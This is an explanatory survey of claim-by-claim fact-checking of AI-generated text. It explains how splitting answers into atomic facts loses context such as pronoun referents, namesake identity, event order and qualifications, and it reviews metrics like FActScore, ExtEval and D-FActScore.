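# Checking AI-generated text sentence by sentence: what is lost when claims are separated from their context

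## Why answers are checked in pieces, and what the pieces lose

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Researchers call content a hallucination if it is false or if the text's source does not support it. A text lacks factuality when it gets facts about the world wrong, and it lacks faithfulness when it departs from a particular source document, such as the article a model is summarizing. Either fault can occur without the other. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. A model may say yes based on its training, and may even be right, but the answer is unfaithful if the policy document it was given never mentions such support.

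*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking factuality requires a wide search for evidence, while checking faithfulness requires only the source document. For both, a program usually splits the answer into small claims, compares each one with the evidence, and combines the verdicts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for long answers, and *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) still describes it as the dominant approach. AI developers also count errors by claim. The safety documentation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes the percentage of claims in which a grading model with web access found a factual error.

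### The pipeline on a short answer

Suppose that the source document is this invented page of local history:

> Maria Lindqvist founded the Norrby Observatory in 1931. A fire damaged the dome in 1940, and volunteers repaired it within weeks. The town closed the observatory in 1943 because it could not buy fuel. The observatory reopened for one summer in 1952.

A model that has read the page writes:

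> Maria Lindqvist founded the Norrby Observatory in 1931. It closed in 1943 and reopened in 1955.

The first step is decomposition. A splitter, usually a language model, breaks the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The second step retrieves the source passages relevant to each fact. In the third, a model called a verifier decides whether those passages support the fact.

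| Atomic fact | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lindqvist founded the Norrby Observatory. | First sentence | Supported |
| The founding took place in 1931. | First sentence | Supported |
| The Norrby Observatory closed in 1943. | Third sentence | Supported |
| The Norrby Observatory reopened in 1955. | Fourth sentence, which gives 1952 | Contradicted |

Each step involves choices. Splitting a text requires choosing which statements to check. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives an example where the splitter drops the remark that little else is known about a woman's whereabouts, since no source could confirm it. FActScore's extraction method suits only biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Later systems such as SAFE and VeriScore came out of attempts to handle other subjects and leave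 out claims that nobody can verify. Verifiers also differ. Min and colleagues gave a language model a prompt containing Wikipedia passages and the atomic fact, and asked "True or False?". Other designs use a smaller model trained to recognize when one text entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too.

The last step, aggregation, turns many verdicts into one score. Min and colleagues take the share of atomic facts that the knowledge source supports:

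$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here *y* is the answer, *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of its atomic facts and *C* is the knowledge source. The bracket equals 1 when *C* supports the fact and 0 when it does not. The observatory answer scores 3/4, or 0.75. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over all the prompts it answers. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent on biographies that human annotators checked against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues attach three conditions to the formula: whether the source supports a fact is not reasonably disputable, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

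A stricter rule fails the whole answer when any one claim fails, and Yu and colleagues use it so that sound claims cannot mask a bad one. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives error rates by claim and by response for the same models. For the older model o3, 12.7 percent of claims were incorrect, while 22.0 percent of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 in its thinking mode, the two figures were much closer, at 4.5 and 4.8 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the strict count, based on whether a response contains any error.

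### How studies score a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a hallucination detector, because sound and unsound texts are rarely equally common. If nine sentences in ten are sound, a detector that passes everything is 90 percent accurate but finds no errors. Studies therefore report precision (the share of flagged items that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong items that the detector flags), or their harmonic mean, the F1 score.

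Three other measures recur in this field. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a detector labels correctly, averaged across the classes, so with two classes random guessing scores 50 percent. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUC-ROC applies to detectors that output a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sound text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsound one, and random guessing again gives 50 percent.

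### Why designers split

A single error is easy to miss in a long text. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) had a small entailment model check whole news summaries against their full source articles. When the model flagged a summary, it was usually right (precision 0.833), but it missed almost half of the faulty summaries (recall 0.517). They attribute the misses to dilution, in which a local contradiction is averaged out among correct statements. Their system, HallDetect, splits each summary into claims and uses the same verifier. Its recall was between 0.96 and 1.00, depending on which model did the splitting.

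That comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the summary, because HallDetect also splits the source article into chunks of several sizes. It also flags a summary if the evidence against any one claim outweighs the evidence for it, a rule that raises recall by design. Precision fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, so more than a third of the flagged summaries were flagged wrongly.

Small claims are also easier to match with evidence. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that entailment models judged summaries badly because they had been trained on pairs of sentences but were given whole documents. Splitting the documents into sentences, scoring the sentence pairs and combining the scores raised balanced accuracy to 74.4 percent, 5 points above earlier work. This argument is weaker now that language models can read long documents in one pass, though Yu and colleagues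 still argue that a long context can overwhelm a verifier and hide a subtle contradiction.

The best evidence for splitting answers into claims concerns error localization, which means identifying the part of an answer that is wrong. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 408 answers, once with a single prompt asking for the unsupported passages and once with their full claim-based pipeline. The pipeline was only somewhat better at telling bad answers from good ones, with an F1 of 0.776 against 0.727, but it was much better at marking the right words. Its F1 for overlap with the passages that people had marked was 0.404, against 0.081 for the single prompt. The comparison rests on one modest model, but the pattern makes sense, since a reviewer can use a claim's link to its sentence to find the error. *Enoki* (2026) takes localization further by tying each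 fact to particular words of the answer. In the observatory answer, such a method would aim to mark only "1955".

Splitting also allows partial credit, which a single verdict on a whole sentence cannot give. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Two of their example biographies score 66.7 and 10.0 percent by atomic facts, but both would score zero if every fact had to be supported.

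### The assumption underneath

The pipeline takes for granted that a text is sound if each of its parts is. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, spelled out this premise and showed that it can fail. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, call it the independence assumption, because the verifier judges every claim without regard to the others. Consider a second answer about the observatory:

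> A fire damaged the dome of the Norrby Observatory in 1940. The town closed the observatory in 1943. It reopened in 1952.

The source supports every fact here, so the answer scores 1.0. Yet a reader will probably conclude that the fire led to the closure and that the observatory has been open since 1952, both of which the source contradicts. A better verifier would not help, because each verdict is already correct. Stricter aggregation would not help either, because when every fact passes, the minimum score is 1.0, the same as the average.

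Splitting an answer into sentences loses information for two reasons. First, the meaning of a sentence depends on the sentences before it. Yin and colleagues call a sentence context-dependent if a reader who has only the source document cannot fully understand it and needs something from earlier in the answer. Second, relations between sentences are themselves claims. The second answer conveys that the fire led to the closure, but this claim is in neither the sentence about the fire nor the sentence about the closure, so a splitter that works sentence by sentence will not list it. A cross-sentence error is an error of this kind, which lies in how sentences combine and cannot be seen in any sentence read alone.

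Min and colleagues found that some facts in their data depended on others. Their annotators labeled about 14 percent of the facts from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as irrelevant. Most of these depended on an earlier fact that was unsupported. For example, if an answer invents a second observatory, a sentence about the telescope there describes nothing real. Min and colleagues also warned that FActScore may not suit human writing that contains intentional or implicit deception. A true but misleading text can fairly be called deceptive, whether or not anyone intended it.

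### Four things that go missing

Context fragmentation is the loss of information when a verifier checks a unit without the text around it. It takes at least four forms, which need different repairs.

The simplest thing to lose is what a pronoun refers to. "It reopened in 1952" could be about an observatory, a railway or a pub. Linguists call the link between a name and a later pronoun coreference, and splitting breaks it. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that a splitter cuts at its conjunction, leaving a second claim that "He" received the Nobel Prize in 1921. An automatic check of the whole set of claims gave the set a perfect score, and only a check of each claim by itself caught the pronoun. Splitters can leave such gaps even when they are otherwise very accurate. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*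 (2026), two of the authors read 410 extracted claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original answer and three omissions, but some claims did not make sense alone, even though the splitter's instructions required it.

Even a full name may not show which of several namesakes an answer means. "Maria Lindqvist died in 1970" may be true of a singer and false of the astronomer. A checker can miss this error because of how support is defined. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a fact as supported if at least one passage anywhere in the source supports it. Each fact can therefore be supported by a different page, even if those pages are about different people. Chiang and Lee found that language models merge namesakes into a single biography in this way.

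A text can report true events but get their order or causal link wrong. "The town closed the observatory, and then a fire damaged the dome" describes two real events in reverse order. Often the text has no word like "then" for a splitter to detect, because readers assume events happened in the order they are told unless the text indicates otherwise. Zheng and colleagues built a test set from true events retold in a false order.

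The last loss is a missing qualification, as in "The observatory reopened in 1952" without "for one summer". Either the writer of the answer or the splitter can omit it. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, an existing system, puts the population figure in one claim and the year and the exclusion in others, so a source that counts the overseas departments would appear to contradict a correct statement. Another system, VeriScore, keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year would cause the correct population figure to be rejected too.

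If the answer itself omits a qualification, the splitter cannot preserve it. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says her father's annulment removed her from the succession but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. Nearly all its facts are correct. They treat the omission as a problem of recall, which FActScore does not measure, but concede that the boundary between recall and precision is blurry. The effect is well known in journalism. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that headlines that mislead by omission most often leave out background and seldom change the topic. Readers then draw the wrong conclusion without having read a false statement.

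### False alarms and misses

These losses lead to two kinds of mistake. A false alarm occurs when the verifier rejects a sound piece because the words needed to check it are elsewhere in the answer. A miss occurs when the verifier passes every piece of a text that is false or misleading as a whole. Pronouns separated from what they refer to and qualifiers dropped by the splitter tend to cause false alarms. Misses tend to occur when the answer treats people with the same name as one person, puts events in a false order or leaves something out. A separated pronoun can also cause a miss if the verifier guesses wrongly what "it" refers to and finds support for the wrong thing.

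False alarms are common in practice. Oukelmoun and colleagues name coreference as the main bottleneck of their pipeline, because it reports false contradictions when pronouns are separated from distant names. Strict aggregation, which flags a whole text if any claim is rejected, makes the problem worse. ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore data averaged about 35 atomic facts. If a verifier wrongly and independently rejected 2 percent of true facts, it would flag about half of all error-free biographies of that length (1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.51).

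A reviewer can recognize a false alarm by reading the flagged sentence. Decontextualization, which rewrites a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone, can prevent many false alarms by restoring a missing name or date. It does little to catch true claims arranged to imply a false sequence of events, because each claim is still true after rewriting.

Misses are harder to count, because the standard human scores used to evaluate detectors miss the same errors the detectors do. Liu and colleagues compared their system's scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies and found a correlation of about 0.9. But the human score for a biography is the share of its atomic facts that annotators marked as supported. A biography that combined true facts about two different people could therefore get full marks from both the system and the annotators, and their agreement would make the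 correlation look better.

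## Summaries made only of copied sentences

Errors that sentence-by-sentence checking misses are easier to count in extractive summaries. An extractive summary consists of sentences, or parts of sentences, that a program copies from the source document, whereas a model writes an abstractive summary in its own words. A copied sentence cannot contain a name or date that the source lacks, so nearly every error in an extractive summary must come from how the program combines the copied pieces.

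Researchers had tended to regard extraction as safe, and some automatic metrics are built on the assumption that extractive summaries are faithful. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested this assumption in *Extractive is not Faithful*. They took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard English news dataset, and collected a summary of each from 16 extractive systems, 1,600 in all. The systems kept the copied pieces in their original order. Four annotators, two of whom also wrote the paper, spent about three months labeling the problems. Two people labeled each summary independently and resolved their disagreements together. For the most subjective category, a summary counted as having the problem only if both annotators said it did.

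Language models that write their own summaries have largely replaced these systems, but the study remains useful for isolating errors between sentences.

### Five kinds of problem

One of the articles begins by saying that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail to reach the top. It then says that climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash, and that this is why an Indian army team plans to collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the sentence that starts with "That's why", but left out the text about trash between them. In the summary, "that" refers to the failed climbs, so the army seems to be going because so few people reach the summit. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect coreference, meaning that a pronoun, or a phrase such as "the man", refers to one thing in the source and another in the summary.

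Another system copied fragments of sentences. Its summary opened with "That's why", so a reader cannot know the reason for the expedition. This is incomplete coreference, where an expression has no clear referent. Further down, the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" stood directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died for the cleanup. According to the article, they died trying to climb the mountain. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect discourse, where a linking word or a fragment attaches to the wrong neighbor and the reader infers a relation that does not exist. A third summary started with "But they do leave their trash", which is incomplete discourse because there is nothing before "but" for it to contrast with.

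The fifth category, other misleading information, covers summaries that leave a wrong impression even though their pronouns and the links between their sentences are intact. An article about a steak-eating contest describes teams of football players and wrestlers who lost badly to a 124-pound mother of four. One summary kept the athletes, the remark that the contest "wasn't even close" and the 13 pounds of steak, but left out the woman. A reader would assume the athletes won.

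| Problem | Summaries affected | Does the source entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 63 (3.9%) | No |
| Incomplete coreference | 247 (15.4%) | Usually, but the meaning is ambiguous |
| Incorrect discourse | 18 (1.1%) | No |
| Incomplete discourse | 171 (10.7%) | Usually, but the meaning is ambiguous |
| Other misleading information | 79 (4.9%) | Usually, but readers may get a wrong impression |
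| At least one of these | 484 (30.3%) | |

A verifier that reads one sentence at a time is unlikely to detect any of this. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a language model the source document and a single summary sentence, and prompts it to judge whether the source directly supports every factual claim in that sentence. A whole sentence copied from the source should therefore pass. The prompt's guidelines also count a bare connective such as "In summary," as faithful because it has no factual content. In the Everest summaries, though, connectives like "but" and "that's why" cause the problem.

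### How many of these are errors

The 30.3 percent figure depends on a broad definition of unfaithfulness. Only summaries in the two "incorrect" categories fail the usual test of whether the source entails the summary, and there are at most 81 of these, or 5.1 percent. The rest are ambiguous or slanted, and Zhang and colleagues accept that these are less severe and could reasonably be counted separately.

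In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) propose a third verdict, "ambiguous", for summaries with several reasonable readings that lead to opposite judgments of faithfulness. They give the example of a two-sentence source: "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The summary "He eats an apple" is true if "he" is John and false if "he" is Jack. They suggest filtering out ambiguous summaries before scoring the others. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) also gives ambiguous cases their own class, and lists ambiguity in the human labels as a key limitation of existing benchmarks.

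A third verdict would help, but the "incomplete" categories mix trivial cases with serious ones. In one summary, a sentence about California's utilities commission fining the energy company PG&E precedes a sentence about the number of electricity customers listed on "its website". The pronoun is ambiguous, but most readers will guess that it refers to PG&E, since a regulator does not have electricity customers. Another summary contains the fragment "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The source article attributes the claim to early news reports, limits it to births in the United States, and then reports that it was wrong because quintuplet girls had been born in San Antonio in 1959. Zhang and colleagues label the fragment as incomplete discourse, although the source contradicts it. The strict figure of 5.1 percent is therefore probably somewhat low.

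The rate also depends on which systems are in the sample. Two of the 16 were oracles, which choose the pieces that overlap most with a human-written reference summary and so cannot work on an article that has none. They tend to take sentences from the middle of an article, where pronouns and connectives depend on earlier text. The oracles accounted for 167 of the 578 problem labels in the study, and the one that copied fragments had the most labels of any system, with 104 across its 100 summaries. The simplest system, which copies the first three sentences of every article, had 5. Those sentences are consecutive in the source, so pronouns were rarely separated from their referents.

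These counts exclude errors in relations that a reader infers without a linking word. Zhang and colleagues left such relations out because they were rare in the data and annotators would have struggled to agree on them. The observatory answer that mentions a fire next to a closure and leaves the reader to connect the two would therefore not count as incorrect discourse, although an annotator could still have called it misleading.

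### What existing metrics detected

Zhang and colleagues tested five automatic metrics against the human labels. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. FactCC is an entailment model that scores each sentence, and DAE checks the grammatical links between words within a sentence. QuestEval generates questions from the source and the summary and compares the answers. BERTScore compares words using numerical representations that reflect the surrounding text.

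They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. For the total number of problem types in a summary, BERTScore reached 0.37. The other four scored between −0.04 and 0.17.

The designs of FactCC and DAE explain their poor results. FactCC was trained on examples in which an unaltered source sentence was always faithful, so it in effect learned to rate copied text as faithful. HeterGraph, one of the 16 systems, received an average FactCC score of 1.00, the maximum, although annotators had found 24 problems in its 100 summaries. DAE checks only within sentences, and a copied sentence matches its source exactly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERTScore may have done better because its representation of a word changes with the words around it.

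### ExtEval

Their own metric, ExtEval, looks directly for the breaks that copying causes. It has four parts:

- **Incorrect coreference.** A coreference model groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, once in the source and once in the summary. ExtEval reports a problem if the same expression falls into different groups in the two texts.
- **Incomplete coreference.** ExtEval reports a problem if a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase like "the man", but the corresponding group in the source starts with an earlier mention.
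- **Incorrect or incomplete discourse.** ExtEval searches for linking terms such as "but", "however" and "meanwhile", and reports a problem if the neighboring sentence that the term needs is missing. It does the same for fragments that have lost the preceding part of their sentence. It cannot tell the two discourse categories apart.
- **Sentiment bias.** A sentiment model scores every sentence. ExtEval takes the difference between the average for the summary and the average for the source.

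ExtEval adds up the scores from its four parts. The first three each give 0 or 1, and the last gives a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how each metric correlated with the human labels. The last row uses only the part of ExtEval designed for the problem in that column.

| Metric | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse | Other misleading | All problems |
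|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| FactCC | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| ExtEval, total | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| ExtEval, matching part | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.14 | – |

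ExtEval did best at catching words such as "but" or "she" when the sentence they depend on was missing. It did much worse on pronouns that seem to refer to someone or something, but the wrong one. Of the 32 cases of incorrect coreference it reported, 28 were real, a precision of 87.5 percent. But annotators had marked 60 cases for this comparison, so its recall was only 46.7 percent. Sentiment was a weak guide to misleading summaries. The steak-contest summary, for instance, misleads because it leaves out the winner, which need not change the tone.

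The correlation of 0.54 probably overstates how well the metric works, because Zhang and colleagues drew up its lists of pronouns and linking terms from words that were frequent in the same data they tested it on. On a separate set of summaries from four extractive systems, the metric's correlation with expert ratings of faithfulness was between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the type of correlation, though this was still about as good as BERTScore.

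A detected coreference error is sometimes easy to repair. An article about a North Korean ship held in Mexico reports that "they", meaning the crew, will soon be sent home. In the summary, this sentence followed one about "the vessel and crew", so the ship seemed to be going home too. A simple program replaced the pronoun with the article's first mention of the same people, "the crew members'", which is ungrammatical in the sentence but correct. The program fixed 16 of the 28 real errors that ExtEval had found.

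Apart from its sentiment check, ExtEval does not work on abstractive summaries. Its other checks have to find the same expression in the source and the summary, and a model that writes in its own words may not reuse the source's expressions.

### The same errors in newly written summaries

Abstractive summaries contain these errors too, alongside many others. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected labels for 2,250 summaries from early neural models in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Their typology, FRANK, has seven kinds of error, two of which concern relations between statements. A coreference error is a pronoun or other reference with a wrong or missing referent, which covers both the "incorrect" and "incomplete" coreference of the extractive study. A discourse link error is a wrong connection between statements, such as a false cause or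 a false order in time. For example, in the source, scientists must sequence a virus's DNA and later run clinical trials, but the summary puts the trials first.

Annotators judged one sentence at a time but saw the whole summary, because otherwise they could not have found coreference and link errors. They found none of these errors in the dataset of single-sentence summaries. In the other dataset, CNN/DailyMail, summaries average three sentences, and the two most common kinds of error were coreference errors and wrong entities. Better models made fewer errors overall, mostly because they got more of the facts within each sentence right. Coreference and link errors therefore made up a larger share of the remaining errors in summaries by BART and BERTSum, the two strongest models on CNN/DailyMail.

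*FRSUM* (2022) uses the same typology but groups coreference, link and grammatical errors under "other" because they seldom appear in generated summaries. How often they appear probably depends on the model and the length of the summaries.

Metrics had trouble with these errors here too. FactCC's scores had almost no correlation with them, even though its training data included swapped pronouns, and two metrics based on question answering had negative correlations. DAE, which had been close to useless on copied text, did best, because an abstractive model can put a wrong link inside one sentence, where DAE can detect it. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested DAE and two other metrics on FRANK and found that all three generally did worst on errors in the relations between statements.

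### Errors made on purpose

Natural examples of errors in summaries are scarce and hard to label, so Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) create them in *InFi-Check*. A language model writes a summary of a news or encyclopedia article, and other models check that the article supports each sentence. A model then adds one error of a type chosen from categories adapted from FRANK.

The model creates a coreference error by swapping a pronoun or merging two sentences so that one subject's action is attributed to another. In one example, a newspaper reports criminal charges and a district attorney does not return requests for comment. After the merge, the newspaper is the one that does not return them. The model creates a link error by reversing a relation. For example, Disney announces delays after a Hollywood labor dispute ends, but in the altered version the dispute ends after the announcement. Both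 altered sentences are false even when read alone, so this test is only partly about lost context and also about recognizing wrong relations.

Of the 519 summaries in the test set, 252 are sound, 64 contain a coreference error and 30 contain a link error. A model gets credit only if it names the type of error. With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 84.7 percent of the errors in which a sentence states the wrong relation or action, 75.0 percent of the coreference errors and none of the link errors. GPT-5, without an example, identified 16.7 percent of the link errors but reported errors in more than half of the sound summaries.

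These scores understate how often the models notice that something is wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly named only 10 of the 64 coreference errors, but it labeled another 38 as wrong entities, which would still alert a reviewer. The number of faulty summaries that a model marked as error-free is a better measure of misses. The table's first column combines errors in the action, the entities or the circumstances, all of which lie within one statement. The counts exclude a few answers missing from the published tables.

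| Model | Errors within one statement passed (of 135) | Coreference errors passed (of 64) | Link errors passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| o3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| InFi-Checker (Llama version) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Coreference errors were not especially hard for a model to notice when it had the whole summary and the whole source. Reversed links were much harder. The three general models missed between a third and three-fifths of them, compared with about one in twenty of the errors within a statement. There were only thirty examples, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

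The last row shows InFi-Checker, a small model with 8 billion parameters that Bai and colleagues trained on 15,660 examples from the same pipeline. It named 95.3 percent of the coreference errors and 86.7 percent of the link errors. It also reported errors in 25 of the 252 summaries that had none, including coreference errors in 13 of them. On the simpler task of judging whether a summary contains any error, its balanced accuracy was 93.7 percent, not far above GPT-4o's 90.0 percent.

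Much of the advantage disappeared on errors that occurred naturally. On the FRANK summaries, the same version of InFi-Checker named 21.0 percent of the coreference errors and 14.5 percent of the link errors, compared with 5.7 percent and none for GPT-4o. The scoring is harsh, because a summary may contain several errors and a model tends to name only one. FRANK's labels are also uncertain, because annotators who agreed that a sentence was wrong agreed only moderately on the type of error. Still, a fall from 95 to 21 percent suggests that the planted errors differ from natural ones. Bai and colleagues also tested InFi-Checker on errors written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It named 89.1 percent of the coreference errors and 80.0 percent of the link errors, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had followed the same recipes for writing them.

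### Contradictions within an answer

Some faults between sentences don't involve a source. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists two among its 11 types of hallucination. The first is contradiction within the output. In the paper's example, a model recommends a drink called a White Grapefruit Mule, lists white grapefruit juice among the ingredients, and ends by wishing the reader a good Red Grapefruit Mule. The second is structural incoherence, which includes pointless repetition, wrong conjunctions and text that breaks off. The information in an incoherent text may still be correct.

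Checking claims one by one will catch many contradictions, because a consistent source cannot support both of the conflicting claims. The drink recipe passes this check because no source establishes which color is right. Xu and colleagues limit the category to such cases by requiring that the answer otherwise agree with the user's request and with general knowledge.

Their detector, a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the request and the answer together, reached an F1 of 74.5 percent on contradictions and 89.7 percent on incoherence. GPT-4o wrote most of the errors in the test by altering good answers, so natural errors may again be harder to detect. The detector can also report only one faulty passage per answer, and Xu and colleagues suggest splitting longer answers into smaller units. But splitting could hide a contradiction, because neither unit contains an error if the white grapefruit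 and the red one end up in different units.

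## Biographies that merge people who share a name

A text can be consistent with its sources and with itself and still be false if it merges several people into one. Chiang and Lee had Llama-13b-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, write a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages about two men of that name, one a swimmer and the other known for American football. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the other man's year of death, 1970. A reader will conclude that a swimmer called Dick Hanley died in his thirties, which is true of neither man. Yet one of the two pages supports each atomic fact, so the biography's FActScore, the share of its facts that the source supports, is 100 percent.

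A verifier given only the claim "Dick Hanley passed away on December 16, 1970" has to return the same verdict whichever Dick Hanley the biography is about. Replacing pronouns with names doesn't help, because the name itself is ambiguous.

### The AmbigBio test

To produce many such biographies, Chiang and Lee drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. They call the collection AmbigBio. Each name belongs to 4.6 Wikipedia entities on average.

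For each name, a search program retrieved the five most relevant 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt contained these passages, an instruction to write a biography of "the person" using only them, with citations, and a warning that some might be irrelevant. It also included the page titles, which often show which namesake a page is about, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". The five passages covered about 2.2 people with the right name on average, so the models usually had both the opportunity to merge people and the information to avoid it.

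Some answers described each person separately. One covered Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Mormon church born in 1838, and then "an American politician from Pennsylvania" of the same name, born in 1920. Other answers merged people, as in a biography of John Hemming that began with the explorer, born in 1935, then gave him a second man's grammar school and a third man's physics degree from Oxford. This biography has a FActScore of 100 percent, and it reads like an ordinary account of one man's education.

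### How D-FActScore works

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"), keeps the atomic facts but limits which evidence can support them. It has three steps after the text has been split:

1. **Group the facts.** Two facts belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think, from the wording of the text, that they concern the same individual.
2. **Link each group to one entity.** This is the real person in the knowledge source who best matches the group.
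3. **Verify each group against that entity's page only.** Support on a namesake's page no longer counts.

If the facts of an answer *y* fall into *N* groups, the score is

$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where *A<sub>y,i</sub>* is the *i*-th group and *C<sub>i</sub><sup>*</sup>* is the page of the entity linked to it. The only change from FActScore is that *C<sub>i</sub><sup>*</sup>* replaces the whole source. In the automatic version, the linked entity is the one whose page supports the largest share of the group:

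$$e_i^* = \arg\max_{e} \frac{1}{|A_{y,i}|} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,\text{the page of } e \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Trying every entity in Wikipedia would take too long, so the program considers only those in the five retrieved passages.

Suppose a biography contains ten supported facts, six about one man and four about another, and no fact is true of both. Its FActScore is 100 percent. If the text reads as if it describes one man, all ten facts form a single group. The first man's page supports six of them, so the D-FActScore is 60 percent. If the same ten facts were worded to make clear which man each one described, they would form two groups, each with its own page, and the D-FActScore would be 100 percent.

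The score is still an average, which limits how much a merger can lower it. If two pages together support every fact in a biography, at least one of them supports half or more, so the biography cannot score below 50 percent. A biography with eighteen correct facts about a teacher and two about a namesake's criminal convictions would score 90 percent, although the two wrong facts matter more than all the others.

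### What the annotators found

Chiang and Lee hired three freelance fact-checkers to label 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. Each biography had about 21 atomic facts. For FActScore, the annotators could accept support from any Wikipedia page. For D-FActScore, they first decided how many people the text seemed to describe and matched each one to a page. They also looked at every fact in isolation and recorded whom it was really about. The table compares their scores with those of the automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 split and grouped the facts and ChatGPT verified them.

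| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns, which average human judgments for each biography, show the failure most directly. Llama's biographies almost always seemed to be about one person, but their facts came from an average of 1.7 people. Biographies from a March 2023 version of ChatGPT nearly always made clear how many people they described.

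Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu, another open model of the same size, on the human FActScore, but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute the reversal to how the two models write. Llama tends to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which keeps each fact accurate, while Tulu rephrases more but is better at telling namesakes apart. A measure that checks facts one by one therefore gives higher scores to copying, which also caused the errors in extractive summaries.

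The evidence for the reversal is weak. The automatic FActScore already puts Tulu half a point ahead of Llama on the same biographies, so there is no reversal by that measure. Two annotators labeled only 10 of the 100 biographies per model, and on Llama's they agreed on 74 percent of the facts.

There is better evidence that Llama loses far more than it should between FActScore and D-FActScore, though merging may not explain the whole loss. Annotators could use any page to score FActScore, but only the linked person's page to score D-FActScore. A true fact about the right man that appears only on another page, such as his team's, would pass the first check and fail the second. This might explain why ChatGPT lost 6.2 points even though it kept people apart well.

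The automatic version lowers scores less than the annotators did. For Llama, the drop was 8.9 points instead of 16.4. Both methods rank the models in the same order, and GPT-3.5's counts of the people in a text correlated strongly with the human counts (0.93). The correlation for the D-FActScore of individual biographies was 0.75. The automatic score is therefore usable for comparing models but too high to estimate how much of a text is right.

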